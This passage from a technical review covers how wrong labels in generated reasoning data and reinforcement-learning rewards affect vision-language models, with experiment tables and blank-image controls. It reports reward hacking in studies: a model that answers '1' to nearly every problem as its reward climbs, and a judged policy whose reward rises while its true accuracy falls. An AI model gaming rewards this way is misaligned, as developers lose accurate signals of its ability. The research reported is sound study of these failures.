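This is about 0.4% for q = 0.1 but about 95% for q = 0.9. If the teacher misreads one picture in five, gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time on those pictures, and is right 90% of the time on the rest, then 26% of its chains are wrong before the vote. About 20% of the labels are still wrong after the vote, nearly all because of the misread pictures.

Shared errors are likely here because the same teacher model wrote the question and all four solutions. If it misread the height of a bar when writing the question, it may well repeat the mistake in every solution. The student then learns the misreading as the correct answer. Questions whose wording gives away the answer should also pass the filter easily, since the answer does not depend on how the teacher reads the picture.

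Fourteen new questions for each of 28,000 images would make about 392,000. The finished dataset has 350,000 different questions, so roughly four in five of the new ones seem to have passed. Bansal and colleagues do not report how many of the labels are correct. Accuracy rose as they added generated questions, so the labels were good enough to be useful overall, but they could still contain systematic errors on some kinds of picture. A developer could estimate the error rate by having people answer a random sample of the questions. With 300 questions and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

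### Checking chains against known answers

Real questions allow a better check because their answers do not come from the teacher. In *GeoThought* (2025), adding 7,445 generated geometry examples to 6,243 existing ones barely changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 58.43% to 58.46%. Adding only the 4,591 that passed an answer check raised it to 63.43%. Because the filtered set was smaller, its benefit cannot be due to size.

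Bansal and colleagues found much smaller effects. Removing chains with wrong answers raised the average by 1.0 point on ViRL and 0.7 on another dataset, and lowered it by 0.1 to 1.1 points on the other four. But it also shrank each dataset by 39% to 64%. About half the examples therefore gave almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the correct chains were considerably more useful per example than the incorrect ones.

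Discarding every failed chain removes the hardest questions. A common remedy is to show the teacher the correct answer and ask it for a chain that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with a language model trained on its own chains, keeping the questions and the answer check the same. Training on chains written with the answer in view sharply lowered the model's accuracy. In these chains, the model argued backwards from the answer and tended to state it early. Since every chain ended with the correct answer, the answer check could not detect the problem. The risk may be greater with pictures, because a teacher that knows the answer can invent any observation that supports it.

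A safer remedy is to pass the question to a stronger teacher. *MMVistaReason* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions that Qwen3.5-4B answers wrongly in all four attempts. Versions of the model with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters then try each question in turn, with four attempts each, until one attempt matches the known answer. If none does, *MMVistaReason* discards the question as too hard, ambiguous or faulty.

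With 12 attempts per question, one may match the label by luck. If the three teachers guessed at random among four options, at least one attempt would match with probability 1 − (3/4)¹², or about 97%. The model that judges the attempts also considers whether the reasoning is consistent, which should catch some lucky matches. Wrong labels are easier to detect on questions the teachers can solve, because they will keep giving the true answer and never match the label.

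### Plateaus and losses

Training on more generated reasoning does not improve every student model. In the MMFineReason study, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on HoneyBee, and the model's average score over 14 benchmarks fell from 67.6% to 65.1%. Its score on MathVision, a set of competition problems, fell from 53.9% to 37.4%. The same data had raised the average score of the 8B Perception Language Model by 15 points.

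A likely reason is that the newer student was already better than HoneyBee's teacher. Llama-4-Scout scored 69.3% on MathVista in Bansal and colleagues' tests, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 77.2% in Lin and colleagues', though the two teams' settings differ. When the student learned instead from 1.8 million chains written by a much stronger teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, its average rose to 75.0%. Lin and colleagues were comparing their own dataset with a competitor's, and other training settings might have suited HoneyBee better.

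Their results also show that a small dataset can produce much of the gain. Among the datasets that make up MMFineReason, one with about 1.5 million examples gave 73.6%, ViRL gave 72.8% with about 39,000, and a set of only 814 worked solutions gave 71.0%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a few examples of how to apply it. If so, the gain is weak evidence that the student learned to make better use of images.

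Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, found that scores barely changed between 250 and 10,000 training examples. Their results come from a competition in which every team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same settings and could change only the data. The model scored 38.4% before this training. Random samples of one reasoning dataset raised the score to 47.0% with 250 examples, 47.5% with 1,000, 47.2% with 5,000 and 46.7% with 10,000. The number of training steps was fixed, so a larger sample meant fewer passes over each example, whereas in HoneyBee the number of steps grew with the data. The results therefore do not rule out gains from more data with longer training.

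Size also helps to explain why studies disagree about selecting questions by difficulty:

| Dataset | Selection by difficulty | Same size as the comparison set? | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoneyBee experiments | Equal numbers at most levels | No, smaller | 40.1% → 34.6% |
| OpenMMReasoner | Filter based on the teacher's success rate | No, smaller | 55.2% → 51.3% |
| MMFineReason | Hardest 7% | No, smaller | 75.7% → 73.3% |
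| Shin and colleagues' 1,000 examples | Moderately hard and harder questions | Yes | 47.5% → 49.1% |

The MMFineReason figure for the full dataset includes a later stage of reinforcement learning, so the loss from using only 7% may be smaller than it looks. In all three comparisons of unequal size, the selected set did worse than the larger one. Selection helped when the two sets were equally large, but keeping only the hardest questions gave a lower score than a looser cutoff. Shin and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each question 16 times. Training on questions it solved at most eight times gave the 49.1%, while those it solved at most three times gave 47.2%, and those it solved at least 15 times gave 44.0%. Questions that a model almost never solves are probably also more likely to have wrong labels.

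The best difficulty for training examples also depends on the student model. Lin and colleagues found in the MMVistaReason study that a student with 9 billion parameters did as well with 124,000 moderately difficult examples as with all 528,000, whereas smaller students gained from the broader set.

An average score can also rise because the training data resemble one large benchmark. Nearly half the questions in Shin and colleagues' competition came from LiveXivTQA, a test based on tables in scientific papers. They had chosen their source dataset partly because it resembled this test. Training on 1,000 random examples raised accuracy on LiveXivTQA from 56.8% to 77.9% but lowered it on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, from 13.4% to 11.2%. Larger random samples did not reverse this loss. Selecting 1,000 examples by difficulty instead raised accuracy on OlympiadBench to 14.4%,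 slightly above the untrained model's score, and kept the gain on LiveXivTQA.

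## Reinforcement learning when some answer labels are wrong

A wrong label affects supervised fine-tuning directly because the model learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the harm depends on which of the model's own answers earn a reward because of the wrong label.

### How good the checker has to be

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above their group's average. They describe the checker by two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that it rewards, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it rewards. The difference decides the direction of training:

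J = TPR − FPR.

Suppose a checker rewards 70% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, so J = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the model is right half the time, the mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.497. A correct response has an average advantage of (0.7 − 0.45)/0.497, or about +0.5, and a wrong one has about −0.5. With a perfect checker, these would be +1 and −1. Training still moves the model towards correct answers, but at about half the speed.

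If the checker rewards 50% of correct responses and 60% of wrong ones, then J = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The average advantage is about −0.1 for a correct response and +0.1 for a wrong one, so training makes wrong answers more common.

In the simplest version of the theory, the share p of wrong responses changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the model improves when J is above zero, stalls when it is zero and gets worse when it is below zero. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes, because there are no correct responses to reinforce.

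Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They ran each program's tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They averaged the results over five runs.

| J | Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
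| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory, and so does the difference between the two checkers with J = 0.3. The equation predicts that a model starting at 12.8% learns more than twice as fast from the checker with no false positives, because false positives add more variance to the rewards.

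The equation does not explain the size of the collapse at −0.1 as well. It predicts that accuracy would initially fall about a fifteenth as fast as it rises with a perfect checker, but accuracy fell further than clean training raised it. Rad and colleagues suggest one reason may be that the model wrote more responses over the length limit as it got worse, and these automatically received no reward.

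The paper's title refers to another prediction, that errors change the rate of learning but not its "fate", or final outcome, as long as J is positive. If so, a developer could compensate for a poor checker with more training. The experiment could not confirm the prediction because it stopped after two passes over the data, while the noisy runs were still behind.

### Random wrong labels on screenshots and pets

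In the programming experiment, the checker's errors were random and independent for each response. A wrong label in a dataset is more persistent, because every correct response to its question is marked wrong each time the question comes up. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on two visual tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

In ScreenSpot, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and must give the point to click. It earns the reward if the point falls inside the target box. The team trained on 500 examples and tested on another 500. To create a wrong label, they moved the box to a random place where it did not overlap the original. In Pets37, the model names the breed of a cat or dog. The training set had four pictures of each of 37 breeds, and the team created wrong labels by replacing the correct breed with another at random.

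| Share of wrong labels | ScreenSpot accuracy | Pets37 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| 0% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 54.7% |

With half the labels wrong, plain GRPO kept about half of its gain on ScreenSpot and four fifths of it on Pets37. With all the labels wrong, it gained almost nothing on ScreenSpot and lost 4.5 points on Pets37. The ScreenSpot scores have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the difference between the scores with 0% and 20% wrong labels could easily be chance.

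The training set stayed the same size, so the runs with more wrong labels also had fewer correct ones. Xu and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping 500 correctly labelled ScreenSpot examples and adding mislabelled ones. Accuracy was 82.2% with no mislabelled examples, 80.8% with 100, and about 78% with 150 to 250. The wrong labels therefore seem to have done some harm even when the number of correct ones was unchanged.

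Xu and colleagues suggest that GRPO tolerates label errors partly because some of them don't affect training. If all eight responses to a mislabelled question give the true answer, all eight earn zero reward and the question has no effect. If so, stronger models should tolerate more errors, but the results for other models show no clear pattern. With half the ScreenSpot labels wrong, Qwen2-VL-2B, which started at 11.2% accuracy, kept 49% of the gain it made with clean labels. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 70.6% and kept 48%, while Qwen2-VL-7B started at 37.2% and kept 63%.

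### Varied answers first, confident answers later

The team's own method changes how varied the model's responses are during training. It measures variety by entropy, which at each step of the response is

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

summed over every token v that the model could write next. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one is nearly certain. For the first 800 of 1,000 steps on ScreenSpot, an extra term in the loss rewards high entropy. This is meant to stop the model from settling on wrong labels early and to keep the responses in each group different enough to compare. For the last 200 steps the term changes sign, and the model concentrates on the answers it has come to favour.

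With half the ScreenSpot labels wrong, the method raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.2%, recovering four of the six points lost. With every label wrong, it reached 75.8%, against 71.0% for plain GRPO. That improvement cannot come from information in the labels, so part of the method's benefit probably has little to do with resisting errors. Rewarding low entropy throughout also helped when every label was wrong, giving 73.2%.

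The two-stage method did not help on every task or with every model. On Pets37, it stayed within a point of plain GRPO at every error rate, and it scored 54.3% with all labels wrong. With half the labels wrong, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 25.2% on ScreenSpot with the method and 32.8% without it. Xu and colleagues explain that in a weak model, early variety in answers can strengthen wrong ones before the model finds a right one. On MMBench-GUI L2, a screenshot benchmark published after the model's knowledge cutoff, training with half the labels wrong gave 53.8% with the method and 53.6% without it.

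The timing of the switch also mattered. With clean ScreenSpot labels, switching at step 800 gave the reported 83.6%, but switching at step 500, 700 or 900 gave 80.4% to 82.0%, slightly below plain GRPO.

### Why a plausible wrong label should do more harm

J offers an explanation for why random wrong labels did so little damage, although applying it to fixed labels is an inference that goes beyond what Rad and colleagues tested. Let α be the label noise rate, and let h be the share of the model's wrong responses that match the wrong label on a mislabelled question. A correct response earns a reward only if the label is correct, so TPR = 1 − α. A wrong response earns one only if the label is wrong in the same way, so FPR = αh. If the model is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled questions,

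J = 1 − α − αh = 1 − α(1 + h),

which is positive as long as α is below 1/(1 + h).

On Pets37, if the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the 36 other breeds, h is 1/36. J is then about 0.49 with half the labels wrong, 0.18 with 80% wrong and −0.03 with all of them wrong. The model improved in the first two cases and got worse in the third, as the sign of J predicts. On ScreenSpot, a wrong click seldom lands in a randomly placed box, so J should be close to zero with all labels wrong, and accuracy barely changed. The training settings also differed. The ScreenSpot runs included a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which in Rad and colleagues' theory limits how much a misleading reward can change the model. The Pets37 runs had no such penalty and made 24 passes over the data, compared with four for ScreenSpot.

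Wrong labels lower J more when they match wrong answers the model already tends to give. If the wrong label matches 90% of the model's wrong responses, J is only 0.05 with half the labels wrong and −0.14 with 60% wrong. Random breed labels would still give a J of 0.38 with 60% wrong.

If a model is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are spread over 36 breeds, a random wrong label matches at least one response in about 9% of groups of eight responses. In the other 91%, every response earns zero, so the label has no effect. If the model instead always mistakes the right breed for the same wrong one, and the label names that wrong breed, the label matches at least one response in 98% of groups.

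Labels written by a model are likely to be of this second kind when they follow what the text or the subject suggests. Suppose 10% of the animal pictures in a dataset show an unusual number of legs, and the labelling model gives the usual number for every picture. If 90% of the student's mistakes on the unusual pictures match those labels, J is 0.81 over the whole dataset but −0.9 on the unusual pictures. The student can therefore learn a shortcut even when the overall J is positive, because always giving the usual number earns the reward on every picture, while counting correctly earns it on only 90% of them.

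The closest experimental test comes from text-only mathematics. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and compared two kinds of wrong label at the same error rates. "Inactive" labels were strings the model was very unlikely to write, while "active" labels were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of other knowledge and reasoning.

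| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Active labels did more harm in every comparison, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. But at 50% the difference in mathematics was less than a point, much smaller than expected from J. The active labels were also harsher than most real ones, because the program kept choosing new wrong answers from the model's latest responses, whereas a fixed wrong label has no more effect once the model stops giving that answer.

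### The dispute over noisy and random rewards

Some text-only experiments seemed to show that the labels hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The paper also reported large gains from training only on labels that were supposed to be wrong.

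Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined those labels, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked as incorrect. Eight of the first 20 they checked were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. After a fuller check using GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data.

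Training on the remaining 12,769 wrong labels gave accuracy 8.5 to 10% lower than training on correct ones. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy was about 1.5% lower than with correct labels.

The wrong labels came from the same model that Zhu and Kang trained, so the model could easily reproduce them. It earned 149% more reward on these labels than on correct ones. After training, its first attempts were more accurate than the untrained model's, but it did worse than the untrained model when given several attempts at each problem. Learning the answer format may have raised first-attempt accuracy while the range of problems the model could solve shrank.

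Another of their results is hard to explain with J. When they replaced the labels with random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8% below the untrained model's. Few responses should match a random number, so J should have been close to zero and accuracy should have barely changed. One possible explanation is that GRPO gives a rare match a very large advantage, about +3.9 for one success in their groups of 16. These accidental rewards may have pushed the model in arbitrary directions, since there were no correct labels to counteract them. J would not capture this because it describes only the average effect of the rewards.

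Zhu and Kang also studied human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

This does not explain why random rewards helped in *Spurious Rewards*, since those did not depend on labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, notes that the gains largely disappeared on newer competition problems and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had memorised the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect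 rewards also raised Qwen3-8B's scores but not those of LLaMA or OLMo, although Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than the older Qwen model.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a fairer test using newly generated arithmetic problems, in which correct rewards produced lasting gains and random or incorrect ones did not. Memorisation may still not be the full explanation. *Checking the Checkers* lists two other possibilities. GRPO's clipping rule may amplify a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, or stronger models may benefit for other reasons.

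Other researchers found that moderate errors did little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and reversed the test results for all the responses in a randomly chosen share of groups. Average scores were within one point of those from clean training with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about two points at 30%, but were substantially lower at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference from clean training at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

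Plesner and colleagues chose new groups to reverse on each pass, so a problem with misleading rewards in one pass usually had correct ones in the next. Averaged over many passes, reversing a share p of the groups multiplies the advantages by 1 − 2p, so their direction stays the same as long as p is below one half. They state that this setup does not represent a checker that consistently misjudges the same kinds of answers.

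They also tried model judges, whose errors are less random. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With the smaller judge, the true score declined later in training while the judge's rewards kept rising.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and kept these errors fixed throughout training. With up to 30% of labels wrong, results were generally close to those from clean training. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Results were worse from 50% for Llama models, and for Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in pre-training data.

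The Qwen result can be consistent with the argument about plausible labels, because J remains positive at 70% if the most common wrong answer accounts for less than 43% of the wrong responses. Mistakes in open-ended mathematics may well be that scattered, but a question about a picture with three or four answer options leaves much less room for mistakes to spread out.

Most of the disagreement could come from differences in the errors, the models and the tests. The errors in Plesner and colleagues' experiments changed from one pass to the next, while those in Zhu and Kang's were fixed and came from the model itself. Qwen's earlier exposure to mathematics made some rewards look more useful than they were. An experiment to settle the disagreement would train several families of models on problems newer than the models, and vary the error rate separately from how often the model's mistakes match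 the wrong labels. It would include a run that rewards only the answer format, to measure how much of the gain is unrelated to correctness. Training would have to continue until accuracy levelled off, because slower learning could otherwise be mistaken for a permanent drop in accuracy.

### Correcting the rewards or the labels

Some corrections adjust the rewards to allow for the checker's known error rates. The simplest replaces each reward r with

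(r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

which averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimate the error rates and use them to remove the bias from GRPO's updates. They report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming with realistic reward models.

A correction based on overall error rates cannot identify which labels are wrong. If GRPO applied the formula above to every response in a group, converting the rewards into advantages would cancel the correction. Zhu and Kang tested a related method on mathematics with half the labels wrong and gave it the true error rate. Neither this method nor four other variants of GRPO improved on the plain version by more than 2% on all benchmarks, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3% below training on clean labels. The first method did not consistently help with the database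 errors either.

Yang and colleagues instead correct individual labels during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the model's most common answer to each question. After a few passes over the data, it replaces the label with that answer if the answer's share of the responses has been rising and the answer has also been the most common one over the previous passes. The method relies on their observation that early in training, accuracy improves on mislabelled questions too, because the model applies what it learns from correctly labelled ones.

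When half the labels were wrong, the method raised average mathematics accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive labels and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. With 90% active labels, accuracy rose only from 21.7% to 25.1%, which was roughly the accuracy before training.

This approach could be risky for questions about images, because a shortcut answer that becomes increasingly common would also satisfy both conditions and could then replace a correct label. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case of this process, in which the majority answer was the only label. Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to almost every mathematics problem, and its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The paper proposes preventing the reward from directly reinforcing the tokens of the final answer.

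A developer can also prepare the model before reinforcement learning begins. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama often reached correct training answers through reasoning that did not support them, which they interpret as memorisation. They further pre-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems. In reinforcement learning with 70% of the labels wrong, only the versions with extra pre-training improved. The improvement was largest when the fine-tuning examples included full reasoning instead of just the final solution.

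### Realistic errors in image data

Xu and colleagues placed their wrong boxes and chose their wrong breeds at random, so their results provide little evidence about labels from a model that misreads pictures in consistent ways. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) is the closest multimodal comparison of the two kinds of error, but it uses supervised learning. It compares medical image classifiers trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model for biomedical images, with classifiers trained on labels with random errors at the same rate.

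The measure is AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On tissue slides and skin lesions, the model's errors led to an AUC 0.08 to 0.20 lower than random errors did. On chest X-rays, where about 28% of the labels were wrong, they led to an AUC 0.027 to 0.044 higher. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones, perhaps because some preserve useful information about which images resemble one another.

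*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) simulates labelling errors that are especially relevant to shortcuts, those of annotators who consult only some of the available inputs, such as the text without the image. The setting is again supervised, but a developer could apply the same idea to GRPO by training once with wrong answers from a model that receives only the question, and once with random wrong answers to the same questions. If the inference from J is right, the first run should harm the model more, mainly on pictures that contradict what the question suggests.

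## Removing the images from training to see what reinforcement learning uses

Because GRPO rewards only the final answer, higher accuracy on visual questions after training may mean that the model reads pictures better, or only that it reasons better about what it has already read. A control run helps to tell these apart. The developer trains a second copy of the model on the same questions, answers and rewards but with every training image blanked out, and then tests both copies with real images. The second copy cannot have learned anything from the training images, so the useful figure is

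share of gain kept = (blank-trained − untrained) / (normally trained − untrained).

### Blank images, wrong images and missing questions

Zhang and colleagues, who found the geometry problem that a model solved only without its image, ran this control on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They trained on Geometry3K, which has about 2,100 training problems, and compared GRPO on the original data with GRPO on three corrupted versions. The first made every image blank, the second paired each question with a random image from the dataset, and the third kept the right images but removed the conditions and the question from the text. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with images and text intact.

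| Training | 3B average | Share of gain kept | 7B average | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | – | 50.9% | – |
| Normal GRPO | 44.7% | 100% | 53.5% | 100% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 50% | 53.2% | 86% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54% | 54.2% | 127% |
| Question text removed | 42.3% | 52% | 53.5% | 100% |

With blank images in training, the smaller model kept 2.53 of the 5.02 points gained from normal training, and the larger 7B model kept 2.26 of 2.63. The 7B share is less precise because normal training added so little that a one-point change in the blank-trained score would move the share by 38 percentage points.

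The pattern held on two other training sets. On MMR1-V0, a mixture of 7,000 visual mathematics problems, training with blank images kept 83% of the gain for the 3B model and 88% for the 7B model. On CLEVR, an older visual reasoning dataset, it kept 72% for the 3B model, and the 7B model scored slightly higher than with normal training (52.4% against 51.9%).

At 3B, normal training beat blank training on all three datasets, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, so the images probably contributed something. At 7B, the order varied by dataset and the gap never exceeded about half a point. Repeated runs can differ by more than that. When Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model three times under each of several conditions, final scores on the Geometry3K test differed by 2 to 3 points within a condition. An average over four benchmarks should vary less, but it seems safest to treat the 7B scores as ties, even where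 random images appear to have an advantage.

### Which problems improved

MathVerse presents each problem in several versions that move information from the text into the picture. Zhang and colleagues' results for the 7B model, trained on Geometry3K, show where the gains arose:

| MathVerse version | Untrained | Normal GRPO | Blank-trained | Normal GRPO, tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
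| Text dominant | 54.8% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 52.3% |
| Text lite | 48.7% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 30.6% |
| Vision intensive | 45.9% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 21.6% |
| Vision dominant | 45.8% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 24.5% |

Both kinds of training helped most where the text contained most of the problem. On the other versions, normal training added 0.8 to 1.9 points. Each version has just under 800 problems, so a point is about eight answers, and gains this small could be due to chance.

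Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found something similar in physics. They redrew 1,000 problems in four versions, ranging from text only to a single picture containing the whole problem. They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images. Accuracy on the text-only version rose from 9.9% to 18.3% after training with real images and to 20.9% with black images. On the all-picture version, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8% with real images and 13.0% with black ones. The gap between the two versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 with real images and 7.9 with black ones, but much of this comes from the higher scores. As a share of text-only accuracy, all-picture accuracy went from 65% to 59% with real images and 62% with black ones, so the models' relative difficulty with pictures hardly changed.

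### The trained models still need images

Despite these results, reinforcement learning did not teach the models to ignore pictures, because removing the images at test time still lowered their scores substantially. Averaged over Zhang and colleagues' four benchmarks, the normally trained 7B model fell from 53.5% to 30.7%, a loss of 22.8 points. The blank-trained model lost 21.6 points, almost the same as the untrained model's 21.7. At 3B, the losses were 18.6 points after normal training, 16.8 after blank training and 15.9 before any training.

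If blank training had taught the model a text shortcut that could replace the picture, the blank-trained model should have lost clearly less than the untrained one. A gain from training without images therefore does not prove that the model learned a shortcut. A model trained with blank images may learn to set up equations more carefully, then apply this at test time to lengths and angles it reads from a real diagram. The control shows only that the developer cannot credit that part of the gain to better vision.

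Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with larger gains. On 601 Geometry3K test questions with images, their 3B model rose from 17.5% to 41.3% after normal training and to 30.0% after training with grey canvases in place of the images, which is 52% of the normal gain. For the 7B model, the share was 78%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%. When they removed the test images, no version of the 3B model scored more than about 5 points above the untrained one.

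### What blank training teaches

One explanation is that a model can solve many of the training problems from the text, but Zhang and colleagues' models did not learn to solve most of them that way. Without images, the 3B model initially solved 7.6% of Geometry3K and the 7B model 9.7%. With five sampled responses per question, those success rates mean that at most 33% and 40% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers, which is enough to learn from. But training with the images blanked raised accuracy on the blanked problems only to 10.4% and 14.1%, and was not clearly better on them than normal training.

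Xiang and colleagues tested how much the text matters by deleting words from it while keeping the images black. Qwen3-VL-4B still gained 26.6 points on MathVerse at its best checkpoint with a quarter of the text deleted, but almost nothing with all of it deleted. On MMK12, a test of school mathematics, the gain fell from 19.0 points to less than one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the images without the question text kept at least half of the normal gain. The models and datasets differ, but together the results suggest that models need some content to reason about during training, which either the text or the picture can supply.

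Some of that content gives away the answer. Deleting only the answer options noticeably reduced the gains in mathematics, which would fit with the options hinting at the answer. In physics, the gains usually persisted when one kind of information, such as numbers or formulas, was deleted. Xiang and colleagues attribute these gains to many weak cues in the text. Their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of such cues from that of useful reasoning practice, because deleting the text removes both.

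Learning the answer format explains only part of the gain. A model can learn the format from empty questions, but training on them produced almost no improvement. Once Qwen2.5-VL-7B was earning 90% of the format reward, it gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with real training images and 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse, the further gains were 9.6 and 3.9 points, so the images mattered more there. On the 497 questions to which the untrained model had already given a readable answer, Ye and colleagues found that grey-canvas training still kept 51% of the gain.

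Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly strengthens reasoning that the language model already has. This would fit with *VOLD* (2025), in which reasoning learned from text alone carried over to visual benchmarks. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) offers a reason: whether the final answer is right depends more closely on reasoning than on perception, so the reward is a weak signal for improving perception. However, training also changes how models process images. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that attention from the reasoning text to the image consistently increased under several training recipes, although it is unclear what the extra attention does.

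### A task that a model cannot learn blind

The share of the gain that remains when images are removed from training depends heavily on the task. Ye and colleagues built a task that requires the image. Each plot has 8 or 12 labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one, so the model must find the point before it can read the value. Without images, the untrained 7B model answered correctly in 0.3% of attempts.

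After 30 steps of ordinary GRPO with real images, accuracy on harder plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 74.0%, and after 100 steps it reached 87.5%. Training on grey canvases produced no gain. Across four pairs of runs, the models trained on real images were on average 35 percentage points more accurate at the end. The setup explains part of this gap, because the models trained on grey canvases almost never received the reward for a correct answer and so had little to learn from.

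A second comparison avoids that problem. Ye and colleagues kept the real images but added captions from which the model could work out the answers. By step 30 the model earned 97 to 99% of the correctness reward, about as much as without captions. But when tested on the images alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without captions. The images and the reward were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that models can learn less from images when the text gives them an easier way to find the answer.

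A developer can get most of the benefit by replacing only part of a dataset. Training on one third constructed plots and two thirds ordinary questions raised accuracy on the 20-point plots by 27.5 percentage points, compared with a gain of 33.0 for plots alone and a loss of 1.0 for ordinary questions alone. On held-out ordinary questions, the model trained on the mixture scored 51.9%, compared with 50.9% for the untrained model, 54.8% after training on ordinary questions alone, and 41.9% after training on plots alone. Each mixture had a single run, and nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for photographs.

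Training with real images does not guarantee visual learning. In two runs, Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model, including its vision encoder, for 400 steps on Geometry3K with its images. Accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the model's score on their paired coordinate plots rose slightly from 45.5% and then fell to about 41%. A developer who tracked only the geometry score would have missed this decline. Its cause is uncertain because these runs differed from the shorter ones in several settings.

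### Rewarding dependence on the image

Some developers change the training objective instead of the data. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, start from 200 errors made by a GRPO-trained model, 67% of which came from misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, computes the probability of each response twice, once with the full image and once with most of it masked, typically 60%. It then adds to the GRPO objective the term

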